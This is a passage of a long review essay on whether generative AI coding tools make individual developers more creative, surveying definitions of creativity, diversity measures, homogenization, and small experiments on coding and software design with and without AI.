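# Does generative AI make individual software developers more creative, and does the effect last?

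## What would it mean for AI to make a developer more creative?

Software developers now do much of their work with help from generative AI models, which produce text or code. A model may suggest a fix for a bug, bring in a technique from a field the developer never studied, or write the whole program. Most researchers studying these tools have asked how much faster people work with them. Fewer have asked, and only more recently, whether individual developers have better and more original ideas when they use them, and whether any such change lasts.

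Developers can become faster without becoming more creative. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With the newest tools, this was because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. Such records don't show whether the code contained a new idea. A developer who ships ten routine features a week instead of five is more productive, but that alone isn't evidence of greater creativity. A developer who spends the week finding a creative way to make those features unnecessary may even look idle.

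The tools have also changed so fast that a result from 2022 may describe a kind of help few developers still rely on. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, completed the line or function that a developer was typing. With ChatGPT, from late 2022, developers could describe a problem in conversation and ask for explanations or alternatives. Coding agents, which spread in the first half of 2025, take an instruction in plain language, edit files, run commands and tests, and correct their own work. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins a project, so the figure is a share of proposals, not of all code. This shift changes when developers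 could contribute their own ideas. Someone using autocompletion still decides roughly how the program will work, while someone using an agent may not see an approach until the agent has already implemented it.

### What counts as creative

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artifacts that are new, surprising and valuable. *Creativity, Generative AI, and Software Development* (Jackson, Ralph and colleagues, 2024) adopted that definition for programming. Suppose an app loses photos whenever a phone's connection drops halfway through an upload. Sending the photo again from the start is valuable, but it is neither new nor surprising. Printing the photo and mailing it would be surprising but not useful. Splitting the photo into pieces, so that the phone resends only the missing ones, was creative when somebody first thought of it. It can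 still be creative for a developer who works it out independently, since Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to one person from ideas that are new to the world. An AI suggestion complicates that distinction because the idea may be new to the developer but common in the model's training data.

Creative acts also differ in size. Jackson, Vasilescu and colleagues use a four-step scale from psychology in *The Impact of Generative AI on Creativity in Software Development*, the longer journal version of May 2025. From lowest to highest, "mini-c" is an insight that is new and meaningful to one person, "little-c" is everyday problem-solving at work, "Pro-c" is the creativity of people with years of professional experience, and "Big-C" is a breakthrough that changes a field. Developers tend to insist that the lower steps count as creativity too. *Contrasting to spark creativity in software development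 teams* (2025), which draws on conversations with professionals, finds creativity at every scale, from designing a new product to debugging and replying to pull requests. Experiments are mostly limited to the lower steps because researchers can't plan for a breakthrough in a two-hour session.

The task must also allow for creativity. In the psychologist Teresa Amabile's account, quoted by Jackson and colleagues, a creative response is both novel and appropriate, and the task must be "heuristic rather than algorithmic," meaning that no known procedure leads straight to the answer. Converting a column of dates from one format to another does not meet that condition, with or without AI.

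Researchers distinguish the creative person (skills, habits, personality), the process by which ideas arise, the product that results, and the surrounding environment, which they call "press". The distinction matters here because AI can change one of these without changing the others. A developer who accepts an agent's ingenious solution unread has delivered a creative product, but has gone through hardly any creative process and has the same skills and habits as before. Another developer might explore ten ideas with a chatbot and then, sensibly, ship the plainest one. AI has made the first developer more creative if we judge the product, and the second if we judge the process.

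Developers emphasize usefulness when they judge creativity. *Seamful AI for Creative Software Engineering*, an article from Google's research division, describes engineers' idea of creativity as centered on reusability rather than novelty, and gives this as one reason people who build developer tools tend to overlook creativity. *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026), which concerns software teams, summarizes earlier research in the same way. The preference makes sense, because colleagues have to maintain whatever a developer invents. It also partly fits Boden's account, in which one form of creativity is combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Still, engineers and psychologists can rank the same solutions in opposite order. If a model steers a developer toward a well-tried component, engineers might consider the result more creative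 while psychologists would score it lower.

### How researchers measure it, and what the measures miss

Psychologists separate divergent thinking, which is producing many different ideas for an open problem, from convergent thinking, which is finding the one answer that satisfies all the constraints. The Alternate Uses Test measures divergent thinking. Participants see the name of an ordinary object, such as a brick, and list as many uses for it as they can in a few minutes. Scorers count the ideas and rate the originality of each by how uncommon it is among other people's answers to the same task.

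In their 2025 agenda, Jackson and colleagues propose using the test with developers alongside studies in real workplaces, because they do not want anyone to trust laboratory results alone. Their caution seems right. As they point out, much of the research on AI and creativity uses short, mostly unconstrained tasks, whereas a developer's idea must fit the existing code, the users' requirements and the hardware. The test is also harder to interpret when the participant uses a chatbot, because the score then reflects the work of both. Researchers cannot isolate the developer's contribution by testing the model separately and subtracting its score. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) notes that nobody has yet validated such human tests for AI models, so a model's high score may not reflect creative ability.

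Ratings by judges come closer to real work. People who know the field score each program or design, preferably without knowing who made it or how, and researchers check whether the judges agree. This follows Amabile's view that a product is creative to the extent that knowledgeable observers consider it creative. But judges who score solutions one at a time may not notice that everyone submitted the same thing. They may also mistake polish for originality, especially in AI output, and they cannot tell from the product alone whether the developer or the model had the idea.

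Researchers can study the creative process by counting "aha" moments, the sudden insights in which a solution becomes clear, as one programming experiment did. But an insight may feel brilliant and be wrong. A developer may also end up with a better program by reading a good answer off the screen, without having any insight, so a low count is compatible with a creative product.

Other measures work on the code directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text or code, in such a way that similar pieces get similar numbers. Researchers can embed every participant's program and measure how far apart the programs lie. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of developer $i$'s program and $d(x_i, x_j)$ for the distance between two of them. The average over all pairs among $n$ developers is then

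$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

A high $D$ means high solution diversity, which is to say that different people solved the same task in different ways. It does not mean that they solved it well, since a broken program can be very far from the working ones. The result also depends on the embedding model. Two programs with the same underlying idea may be far apart because their coding styles differ, and a clever change of three lines may barely alter a program's embedding.

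In real projects, where developers aren't all working on the same task, researchers can count new combinations of libraries (packages of ready-made code). If a project combines two libraries that nobody had combined before, developers would recognize that as one kind of novelty. This count misses inventions that don't involve a new combination, and it includes combinations that are rare because they are pointless, so researchers also need separate evidence of value.

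These measures largely leave out the skill of selecting and adapting ideas. Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 13 software professionals from four companies in February 2026. Several described using AI to lay out options, and the researchers suggest that creativity may be moving from generating ideas toward selecting and adapting them. One technical lead asked for lists of possible solutions with the costs and benefits of each, including options the team had not considered. This is a small set of self-reports from one country. If the suggestion is right, though, a test that rewards long lists of ideas would measure work that the model now does. A better test might give developers a mixed set of suggestions and record which ones they choose and how they change them.

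### When each developer improves and the group narrows

Most of these measures describe one person or one product at a time, while embedding distance describes a group, so individual measures can rise while embedding distance falls, or the reverse. In the photo app example, suppose five developers each propose a solution and judges score the proposals from 1 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Developer | Approach without AI | Rating | Approach with AI | Rating |
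|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Resend the whole photo later | 4 | Send in pieces | 7 |
| B | Resend the whole photo later | 4 | Send in pieces | 7 |
| C | Shrink the photo first | 5 | Send in pieces | 7 |
| D | Send a small preview, then the full photo | 6 | Send in pieces | 7 |
| E | Send in pieces | 6 | Send in pieces | 7 |

Without AI, the five developers produce four different approaches, with an average rating of 5. With AI, every developer gets a higher rating and the average rises to 7, but they all use the same approach. The distance between two proposals is 1 if their approaches differ and 0 if they match, and $D$ is the average distance across all ten pairs of developers. Nine pairs differ without AI, so $D = 0.9$. No pairs differ with AI, so $D$ falls to 0. Researchers call this loss of solution diversity homogenization.

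The judges would say AI made developer E more creative, since E's rating rose from 6 to 7. By the standard of originality it did not, because E was the only one of the five to think of sending the photo in pieces, and now everyone has the same idea. Originality always depends on the comparison group, so the same answers can look highly original in a study that compares AI users with people who worked alone, and not at all original in a study that compares AI users with one another.

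How much the narrowing matters depends on what the team needs. It doesn't hurt a team that needs only one working upload, because the best proposal improved from 6 to 7. But it leaves a team that wanted to compare alternatives without any, and if sending the upload in pieces fails on some older phone, all five solutions fail.

Homogenization also differs from fixation, in which one person stays close to the first idea or example they see and doesn't explore others. Homogenization will result whether five developers each settle on the model's first answer or explore widely and then agree on the best option. Measuring only the final code would not distinguish these two cases.

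### What researchers expected before there was evidence

The usual starting point for this question is the 2024 research agenda by Jackson and colleagues, who come from universities and Google. They first imagined futures ranging from AI as a creative partner to AI that leaves people almost nothing to do. With those futures in mind, they asked four questions, borrowed from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, about each of the creative person, process, product and environment: what does the technology enhance, what does it make obsolete, what does it bring back, and what does it turn into when people overuse it?

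They hope AI will help individual developers be more creative in three main ways. It could help them generate ideas by offering a starting point or suggesting another direction, which would reduce fixation. It could inspire them by showing how other fields solve similar problems. It could also write the code, giving them time to return to the creative work that productivity targets usually crowd out.

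The feared harms come from overuse. Developers who learn to trust the model may stop second-guessing it and stop stepping back to consider the solution. They may ignore alternatives, since people favor items near the top of a list. As the model solves more of their problems, they may lose the skill to solve them and be helpless when it fails. The journal version calls the failure to second-guess "rubber stamping" and broadens the loss of problem-solving skill to a loss of creative skills.

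Some of these expectations conflict. The agenda lists AI suggestions as both a cure for fixation and a cause of it. Both could happen, depending on whether a developer asks for ten options and reads them or takes the first. How developers use the tool would then matter more than whether they have it. Saved time also leads to creative work only if other tasks don't fill it, and the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found could do so.

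The group brainstormed the agenda's entries rather than deriving them from data, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have arrived at different ones. They knew of no research at the time that directly examined how generative AI affects creativity in software development. The agenda is therefore a list of hypotheses, and its influence on later papers is not evidence for any of them.

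In October 2025, twenty-seven people from universities and companies attended Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 25412 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. In one session, groups listed the practices AI could destroy, marked those likely to disappear within one to two years, and wrote down countermeasures. Participants later voted on research ideas, and the top five became the program for a manifesto. In the workshop's report, *Creativity, GenAI, and Software Development*, Jackson, Prikladnicki and colleagues write that participants saw creativity as both more important than before and under serious challenge. The participants hoped for wider creative reach, but feared that heavy automation would make thinking less diverse, narrow the range of solutions and displace reflection.

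That is close to the 2024 agenda, but seven of the agenda's ten authors attended the workshop, so the agreement should not count as independent confirmation. The workshop put more emphasis on creativity as something that happens between people, and it added a research program with five directions. Two are to characterize what creativity in software development looks like and to gather evidence that it has value. Because the field still needs to describe that creativity, it is some way from measuring how AI tools change it. The other three directions concern critical use of AI, the design of better tools, and the synthesis of scattered findings.

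The manifesto, provisionally titled "Creativity is the New Productivity", was due in the first half of 2026. Schloss Dagstuhl's workshop page, *Creativity, GenAI, and Software Development*, still listed it as forthcoming in August 2026, and it seems not to have appeared by early December.

### Two meanings of a lasting effect

In the journal version of their agenda, Jackson and colleagues ask for research on whether AI helps software professionals be more creative, for which tasks, and "whether creativity persists over time". The last phrase can be read in two ways, and each reading needs a different experiment.

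The effect could last in the sense that the gain continues while the developer keeps using the AI. This concerns assisted performance, which is what a person produces with the AI available. For example, a developer's solutions might score 5 without AI and 7 with it in January. The effect has lasted in this sense if they still score 7 with AI in December. The gain might fade as the developer stops reading suggestions carefully, or grow with practice. It might also grow because companies replace their models every few months and the December model is better. A study that does not hold the model fixed would attribute that improvement to the developer.

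On the other reading, the gain remains when the developer no longer has the tool. The relevant measure is then unassisted performance, which is what the same person produces without the AI, including after a period of using it. If the developer scores a 6 alone in December, some of the gain has lasted, perhaps because they learned a technique from the model. A 5 means that the AI helped while they were using it but had no lasting effect. A 4 suggests deskilling, the loss of an ability the person already had. A beginner who relied on AI from the first day and never acquired the ability is a different case, because there is no earlier score to fall from.

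Even the 5 is ambiguous without a comparison group. A similar developer who spent the year working without AI might have improved to a 6 through ordinary practice. In that case, the AI user lost no skill but missed a point of improvement.

The second reading matters more when the model fails and a developer has to notice and find another way, which was the concern in the 2024 agenda. In those situations, the developer has only their unassisted ability to work with. It is fair to argue that the second reading hardly matters for routine code, since developers will have the tools from now on, much as they have compilers.

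## Do programmers have more original ideas when an AI model helps them code?

The most direct evidence on writing code comes from one small experiment, which gives little reason to think that programmers have more original ideas with AI. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) watched 20 people program with and without an AI model. With the model, participants wrote many more correct programs and came up with about as many different ideas as they did alone. But they had fewer moments of insight, and on one kind of task their programs were more alike. The other experiments on creativity in coding are smaller or measure something else, so the conclusion depends heavily on how reliable this one is.

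### Twenty programmers, with and without Copilot

Nineteen of the 20 participants were graduate students, and they had 3 to 12 years of programming experience. Each attended two sessions. In one, they could ask for help in the chat window of GitHub Copilot, which ran GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. In the other, they had only the code editor, with no web search or documentation. Half started with the AI session and half with the other, so practice and tiredness should have affected both conditions about equally.

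Each session had one algorithmic task and one system design task, both in Python, for a total of 80 solutions. The algorithmic tasks limited the time or memory a program could use. One, for example, required a queue whose operations take the same time regardless of its length. The system design tasks required an application or a feature, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts, and had no such limits. Participants had about 15 minutes per task but could take longer.

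Saghi and colleagues turned off Copilot's autocompletion because, in pilot sessions, it often filled in most of the solution before participants had started thinking. Their results therefore apply to help that programmers ask for while writing a short, single-file program. Autocompletion or a coding agent might have a larger effect, since both leave less time to think first.

Comparing people with themselves was sensible, because programmers differ in creativity even without AI. In *Innovating Coding*, Njoku, Amini and Sharafi (2024) gave 77 people standard creativity tests and asked them to write the scoring function for an online JavaScript game. People with higher creativity scores used a wider range of sounds and visual effects. This is only a correlation, and more animations don't necessarily make a game better. But it suggests that when an experiment puts different people in its AI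 and non-AI groups, the work of a few unusually creative programmers in one group could easily be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

To study the creative process, Saghi and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and recorded their voices and screens. Two researchers then labeled 2,591 actions and sorted them into stages, which they adapted from a model of creative thinking that Graham Wallas published in 1926:

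- Preparation is reading the problem and working out what it requires.
- Idea generation is weighing up approaches and choosing a strategy.
- Implementation is turning the strategy into code.
- Verification is testing and debugging that code.

Wallas also made sudden insight a stage, but Saghi and colleagues treated insights, or "aha" moments, as brief events that could occur during any stage. A pop-up asked participants every five minutes whether they'd had one, and the researchers counted only those that both they and the participant confirmed. The researchers also looked for a typical sequence of being stuck, suddenly seeing the answer and feeling pleased.

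### More correct programs, about as many ideas

Two expert raters judged 32 of the 40 AI-assisted solutions fully correct, and 18 of the 40 that participants wrote alone. Thirty-five assisted programs ran without errors, compared with 19 unassisted ones.

Most of this gain came from finishing the program rather than from finding a workable idea. The raters judged whether the underlying approach was valid, even if the code didn't run. They rated only one assisted solution partially correct, compared with 11 unassisted ones, which usually had a sound approach that mishandled some special case. If we include partially correct solutions, 29 of the 40 unassisted solutions had a sound approach, compared with 33 of the 40 assisted ones. Participants working alone often knew what to do but couldn't remember the Python syntax or library function they needed.

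Two researchers then identified the main idea behind each solution, counted the different ideas in each condition, and found no significant difference. The exact totals are unclear because Saghi and colleagues report 18 unique ideas per condition in their text, but their table adds up to 20 without AI and 19 with it. In the table, participants had more unique ideas without AI on algorithmic tasks (9 against 6) and more with AI on system design (13 against 11), but neither difference was significant. With so few solutions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

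Two groups can have the same number of different ideas even if most people in one group choose the same one. To check for this, Saghi and colleagues computed an embedding of each program and measured the distances between programs that answered the same question. They left out incorrect solutions so that these wouldn't inflate the distances. For algorithmic tasks, the AI-assisted programs were 44.9% closer together than those written without AI. A difference that large was rare when the researchers randomly shuffled the "with AI" and "without AI" labels 1,000 times (p = 0.005).

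That percentage comes from only two of the four algorithmic questions. Participants received questions at random, and some questions went to far more people than others. Saghi and colleagues report the ideas for each question both as a number and as a percentage of participants, so we can work out how many people attempted each one.

| Algorithmic question | Attempts without AI | Attempts with AI | Mean distance without AI | Mean distance with AI |
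|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 2 | 0.361 | 0.231 |
| A2 | 8 | 6 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| A3 | 7 | 1 | no comparison | no comparison |
| A4 | 1 | 11 | no comparison | no comparison |

It takes two programs to measure a distance, so A3 and A4 drop out. On A1, the mean distance fell by 0.130, which is 36% of 0.361. On A2 it fell by 0.111, or 50% of 0.223. The statistical model combines proportional changes, and we can get close to its answer by hand. The distances with AI were 0.64 and 0.50 times the distances without it, and the geometric mean of those two ratios is

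$$\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.50} \approx 0.57,$$

a fall of about 43%. The published figure differs slightly because the model also adjusts for who wrote each program and gives the questions different weights.

Only two people attempted A1 with AI, so the 0.231 is the distance between a single pair of programs. The 44.9% is based on at most 12 unassisted and 8 assisted programs. The narrowing appeared on both questions and in every alternative analysis that Saghi and colleagues ran. Some narrowing probably occurred in these sessions, but another 20 students might produce a very different percentage.

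The uneven spread also makes the other results harder to interpret. Eleven of the 20 algorithmic solutions written with AI were answers to A4, which only one person attempted without AI. If A4 was easy, some of the advantage in correctness came from the question rather than from Copilot. Saghi and colleagues tried to make the tasks equally difficult, but their comparisons of correctness and insights don't adjust for which question a participant got.

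Saghi and colleagues found no reliable change for system design. The average distance was 15% higher with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and solutions became more varied on two questions and less varied on the other two. They suggest that an algorithmic problem has few reasonable solutions, and the model tends to offer the same well-known ones. Designing a system such as a calendar leaves more choices, because the programmer also has to decide what it should do.

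Experiments with writers have found a similar loss of diversity, but it's doubtful that this narrowing extends to all the code people write outside the laboratory. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Burtch used the same embedding model as Saghi and colleagues. After ChatGPT appeared, contestants' code became more alike in its wording, such as variable names and the commands for loading data, but their overall approaches did not significantly converge. The one sign of convergence was that contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches on average. Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, also found no consistent rise in similarity within 50 long-lived open-source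 projects.

Burtch proposes that people specify the choices they care about and delegate the rest to AI, so only the delegated choices converge. This could explain both results. A Kaggle contestant has to beat everyone else to win, which is a reason to choose the method personally. A student who pastes a whole exercise into Copilot delegates the method too, and has little to gain from being different. Burtch's data are observational, though, so other changes in the contests or the contestants since 2022 could have hidden an effect of AI.

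### Less time on ideas and fewer insights

Idea generation was the only stage that differed significantly when participants used Copilot. They returned to it less often and spent less time on it than when they worked alone. Working alone, some began with a slow, obvious solution and improved it, while others considered several algorithms before choosing one. When Copilot was available, some gave it the entire problem statement. Others had an idea first and asked Copilot to check it or compare it with an alternative.

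Jackson and colleagues had hoped that if AI wrote the code, developers would use the time they saved for creative work. That didn't happen in this study. Participants spent a total of 703 minutes on the tasks without AI and 566 minutes with it, or about 17.6 and 14.2 minutes per task. But a short exercise is a poor test of that hope, because someone who has a working answer has no reason to stay and look for a better one, while an employee with a free afternoon might do so.

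Participants also had significantly fewer insights with AI during idea generation, implementation and verification alike. The statistical effect was large, but there are several reasons not to interpret it as an equally large loss of creativity.

The researchers identified insights partly by whether the programmer had been stuck. If Copilot supplies a forgotten function name, the programmer never gets stuck or feels the relief of working it out, though the solution may be just as good. Participants in the unassisted sessions also had more opportunities to get stuck than developers normally do without AI, because they couldn't use documentation or a search engine. This restriction probably exaggerates Copilot's advantage in correctness too.

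The assisted sessions were also about 19% shorter. If insights came at a steady rate, the shorter time alone would reduce the number of insights by about a fifth.

An insight also doesn't have to involve an original idea. One participant's "aha" moment was realizing they had misread the question. Another worked out how to solve a problem with dynamic programming, a standard technique that builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems. This may well have been new to the participant, and so creative in Boden's personal sense, but many other programmers would think of it. Some of the insights in the AI sessions came from Copilot, for instance when it pointed out a special case that a participant had overlooked. It isn't obvious that these should count for less if the participant understood and used them.

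The number of unique ideas didn't fall significantly when the number of insights did, which supports this caution. Having fewer insights may still matter for learning or enjoyment. Several participants disliked feeling that the solution wasn't theirs, and one said they "can't be creative when the AI is good enough."

### Four ways of working with the model

Participants used Copilot in four ways, and the number of insights they had varied with how they used it. Eight developed their own ideas and had Copilot implement them. Four wrote their own solutions and used Copilot to check and debug them. Five relied on it at every stage. The remaining three had it generate the idea and write the code, then checked the result closely.

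| Who did what | People | Insights | Insights per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person had the ideas, AI implemented them | 8 | 49 | 6.1 |
| Person wrote the solution, AI checked it | 4 | at least 16 | at least 4 |
| AI helped throughout | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| AI generated the idea and code, person checked them | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

People who came up with the ideas themselves had more than four times as many insights as those who used AI throughout. Saghi and colleagues suggest that developers could make a habit of doing the thinking themselves and letting AI write the code. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

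Participants chose their own way of working. Saghi and colleagues note that people were more likely to use Copilot throughout when they were struggling, so a hard problem may explain both the heavy use and the lack of insights. Participants who quickly saw a solution could ask Copilot to implement it, while those who saw none had to ask it for one. Participants could also work differently on their two tasks, so the figures per person are approximate.

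The originality figures differ much less than the insights do. Saghi and colleagues report a ratio of unique ideas of 0.72 for solutions where AI only implemented the person's idea, 0.66 where it helped throughout, and 0.42 where it generated the idea. The drop to 0.42 may be real, possibly because people who ask the same model for an idea get similar answers, but only three participants mainly worked this way.

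*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments that did assign the roles. In these 20 experiments, with 737 participants, GPT-5 wrote code that draws a picture. In each round, an instructor, either a person or GPT-5, looked at a target image of an animal and described how to bring the drawing closer to it. After 15 rounds, independent judges rated the drawings from human-led groups much closer to the target than those from GPT-5-led groups, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Drawings improved over the rounds with human instructors and got worse when GPT-5 instructed itself. Human instructions averaged 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755, but limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't improve its results.

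This is better evidence than anything in the four groups above that human direction is useful, but it isn't evidence about originality. The goal was to copy an image, so an inventive drawing would have received a lower rating. And because GPT-5 wrote the code in every condition, Hu and colleagues' results don't show how people would have done without AI.

### Other experiments with students

The differences Saghi and colleagues found also appeared in a 2025 experiment where everyone could look things up, which suggests that the lack of documentation wasn't the whole explanation. For *Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli asked 13 students at the University of Bologna to program a simulated robot to find and follow a black path. Seven used the May 2025 version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and six worked without AI. Both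 groups could read the course materials and the documentation. The researchers balanced the groups using a four-minute test of verbal creativity, so neither should have had many more creative people than the other.

The Copilot group's programs were significantly more alike, according to a plagiarism detector that ignores comments and variable names. Some of these students complained that Copilot gave them nearly the same solution when they asked for a different one. But the groups were very small. Six programs make 15 pairs, and each program appears in five of them, so one unusual student can change the average a lot. Another limitation is that the detector compares the structure of the code, which, as Burtch found, can become more similar even when the approaches do not.

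AI didn't improve the quality of the average program here, either. The best performers on the three tracks that students had practiced on came from the Copilot group, but the average was higher without AI on every track. When the researchers made the robot's environment much noisier, the Copilot group's programs did far worse, while the others held up. Baldini and colleagues think this may be because models have few good online examples of robot programming to learn from. If so, the gain in correctness that Saghi and colleagues found may be limited to familiar kinds of problem.

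*Student creativity in the age of AI* (Bešlagić, 2026) reports the largest loss of creativity, but its result is the least reliable of these. Twenty final-year pupils at a secondary school in Sarajevo, in four groups of five, wrote three Java programs. Half used tools such as ChatGPT, while the rest could use notes and documentation. In both of the school's programs of study, the pupils with AI wrote more correct code, but their creativity scores averaged 1.33, compared with 3.11 and 2.89 for the two groups without AI.

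The pupils with AI finished in 15 to 25 minutes, whereas the others used nearly all of their 90 minutes. The score partly counts how many different elements and strategies a pupil included, and someone who works four times as long can include more of them, a problem Bešlagić acknowledges. There was also only one rater, who could see which pupils had used AI because the labels on the programs hid their names but included "AI" or "NAI." With five pupils per group, Bešlagić reasonably didn't test for statistical significance.

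The originality part of that score compares each program with all the others, half of which came from AI users. A different comparison group can reverse the result. In *Measuring creativity in computer programming* (2024), researchers scored the originality of students' solutions to one problem, then had ChatGPT solve it. ChatGPT's programs scored higher than the average student's, but they would lose that advantage if the whole class submitted them.

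All three experiments that compared coding with and without AI recruited students or pupils, and none set out to test coding agents. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on creativity with professional developers. The effect on professionals could be better or worse than the effect on students. Professionals know more alternatives and may reject an ordinary suggestion, but they also have deadlines and may be glad to accept it.

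*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) provides the closest evidence on tools that produce the whole artifact. In this study, graduate students built business websites from plain-language descriptions, mostly with an app builder called Lovable. Only 3.4% of the 440 judgments they spoke aloud in nine recorded sessions concerned originality, even though the grading rewarded original design. That percentage may change because an AI model did the first round of labeling on the recordings and people are still checking it. The study also had no group working without AI, and students may consider originality just as rarely when they judge designs they made themselves. Still, programmers are unlikely to reject a solution for being ordinary if they never consider whether it is original.

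### Would it help to make the tools less convenient?

Saghi and colleagues propose adding friction, meaning small, deliberate obstacles that keep programmers involved in the thinking. Their participants often asked Copilot for ideas or an outline and got a complete program instead. Several found it easier to accept that program than to reshape it into what they had wanted, which could lead to fixation. A tool with friction would return only ideas when asked for ideas. It might also describe an approach and wait for the programmer's approval before writing code.

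They haven't built or tested such a tool, and they say it might just slow people down. The case for it depends largely on the link between effort and insight, but as we saw, more insights don't necessarily mean more original programs. Effort can also get in the way of creativity. In the robot experiment, the students without Copilot said that getting a program to work took so much effort that they could hardly explore different strategies. A pause before coding begins seems more promising than making the coding harder, because programmers would keep the AI's help and have a chance to consider another approach.

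Boussioux and colleagues propose something similar, and suggest that it needn't take extra time. While the tool was generating a page, students in their recordings spent 61% of the time just waiting. A tool could use that time to prompt them for a visual reference or a description of what the site should not look like. This idea is also untested. A fair test would randomly assign programmers to a tool with or without the extra step, give everyone the same amount of time, and have judges who don't know which tool was used score the originality of the finished programs.

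## Does AI help developers design software and think of new features?

Deciding what a program should do and how its parts will fit together leaves more room for original ideas than most coding exercises do. In Saghi and colleagues' experiment, programs did not reliably become more alike when participants designed a system with AI. In the studies of design so far, AI has given developers extra features to consider, most of them fairly ordinary. Nobody seems to have tested whether software professionals produce more creative designs with AI than they do alone.

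### Eighteen pairs and a bicycle-parking app

For *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (2026), Jackson, Liebel and colleagues recorded 36 software professionals in the United States with an average of 11 years' experience. Working in pairs, mostly over video calls, they had up to 90 minutes to design a mobile app that helps students find bicycle parking on or near campus. They started from a requirements document with pictures of the screens and six features, such as getting directions and reading reviews. They could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, as much or as little as they liked through a chat window. The researchers told them only that completeness mattered, and did not ask them to be creative.

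Two researchers then searched the finished designs for creative elements, which had to meet all three of Boden's criteria. They called an element new if the requirements document neither mentioned nor implied it, surprising if they couldn't have predicted it from the requirements, and valuable if it served the app's goals or helped solve the problem. They excluded user login because it is a routine feature, and filtering search results the way Google Maps does because it wasn't surprising. They counted the use of police records to find out where bicycle thefts happen.

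The researchers traced each element of the design document back through the recorded conversation and the chat log, then assigned it to a single source.

Thirteen of the 18 designs contained at least one creative element, for a total of 29. People came up with 15 of these, the AI alone with nine, and people and AI together with five. Experience was the most common human source, accounting for eight elements. One pair added a detector for lewd photos because one partner's employer handles a lot of images. In most of the joint cases, a person had the idea and the AI filled in the details. For example, one pair thought the city might pay for the app if it received usage statistics, and asked the AI which ones to collect.

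An element counted if it was surprising compared with the requirements document, which is a fairly low standard. Content moderation counted, although many apps that publish reviews already have it. So did tracking bike park occupancy, which appeared in four designs and came from the AI in three of them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's ideas were not entirely surprising and mostly concerned standard functions. Several of these ideas would score low for originality. The AI seems to have been better at pointing out what a design lacked than at making it unusual.

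### Did the AI add ideas or replace them?

Five of the 16 pairs who used the AI had no creative elements in their designs, while both pairs who did without it had some. That might suggest that the AI held people back, but two pairs are far too few to tell. If we picked two of the 18 pairs at random, the chance that both had a creative element would be

$$\frac{13}{18} \times \frac{12}{17} \approx 0.51,$$

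so we would see this result about half the time even if the AI made no difference.

We can learn more by regrouping the published counts according to how each pair used the AI.

| Use of the AI | Pairs | Elements from people | From both | From the AI | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Looking things up | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Generating parts of the design | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.6 |
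| Producing the whole design | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |

The total number of creative elements per pair hardly varies, but their source does. The seven pairs who did the design themselves came up with 12 elements of their own, or 1.7 per pair. The 11 pairs who had the AI generate some or all of the design came up with three of their own, or about 0.3 per pair. This is what we'd expect if the AI's ideas replaced people's ideas instead of adding to them.

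There are other explanations, though. The pairs chose how to use the AI, so those with fewer ideas may have asked it to do more. The tracing method also credits an idea to whoever mentioned it first. If the AI brought up occupancy tracking in its first answer, we can't know whether the pair would have thought of it later. And the numbers are so small that one inventive pair could change an average considerably.

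A design with few creative elements doesn't always mean that its designers lacked ideas. One participant liked the AI's suggestion that users could share their favorite bike parks, but the pair left it out of the design. Another pair thought of a button for reporting a closed bike park and dismissed it as "feature creep." Leaving out good ideas may have been right for a first version.

People did nearly all the rethinking of the problem. In a companion paper about the same sessions, *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), Jackson, Cha and colleagues report that five pairs used the AI to explore the problem, for instance by asking how many users to expect. But the researchers never saw the AI reframe the problem or point out a complication on its own. One pair that didn't use the AI put the feature list aside and asked what would make a parking place safe, vacant and close,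 which led them to police theft records and a count of free spaces.

Starting from an AI draft also seems to have discouraged people from looking for alternatives. Only three pairs asked for a second version of something the AI had produced. Two of those pairs still had no creative elements in their designs, so asking the same model for another draft may not help much. However, a participant whose design had four creative elements said that leaving the routine parts to the AI gave the pair more time to discuss the rest. This is the benefit hoped for in the 2024 research agenda, but it is one person's impression.

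The study can't establish how much AI helps developers today. The sessions took place between autumn 2023 and early 2024 and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. A current model might well question the requirements. The study also had no control group, because the two pairs who worked without the AI had chosen to do so. Everyone worked with a partner, so the results are weak evidence of how AI affects a developer working alone.

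### Do detailed requirements limit the ideas?

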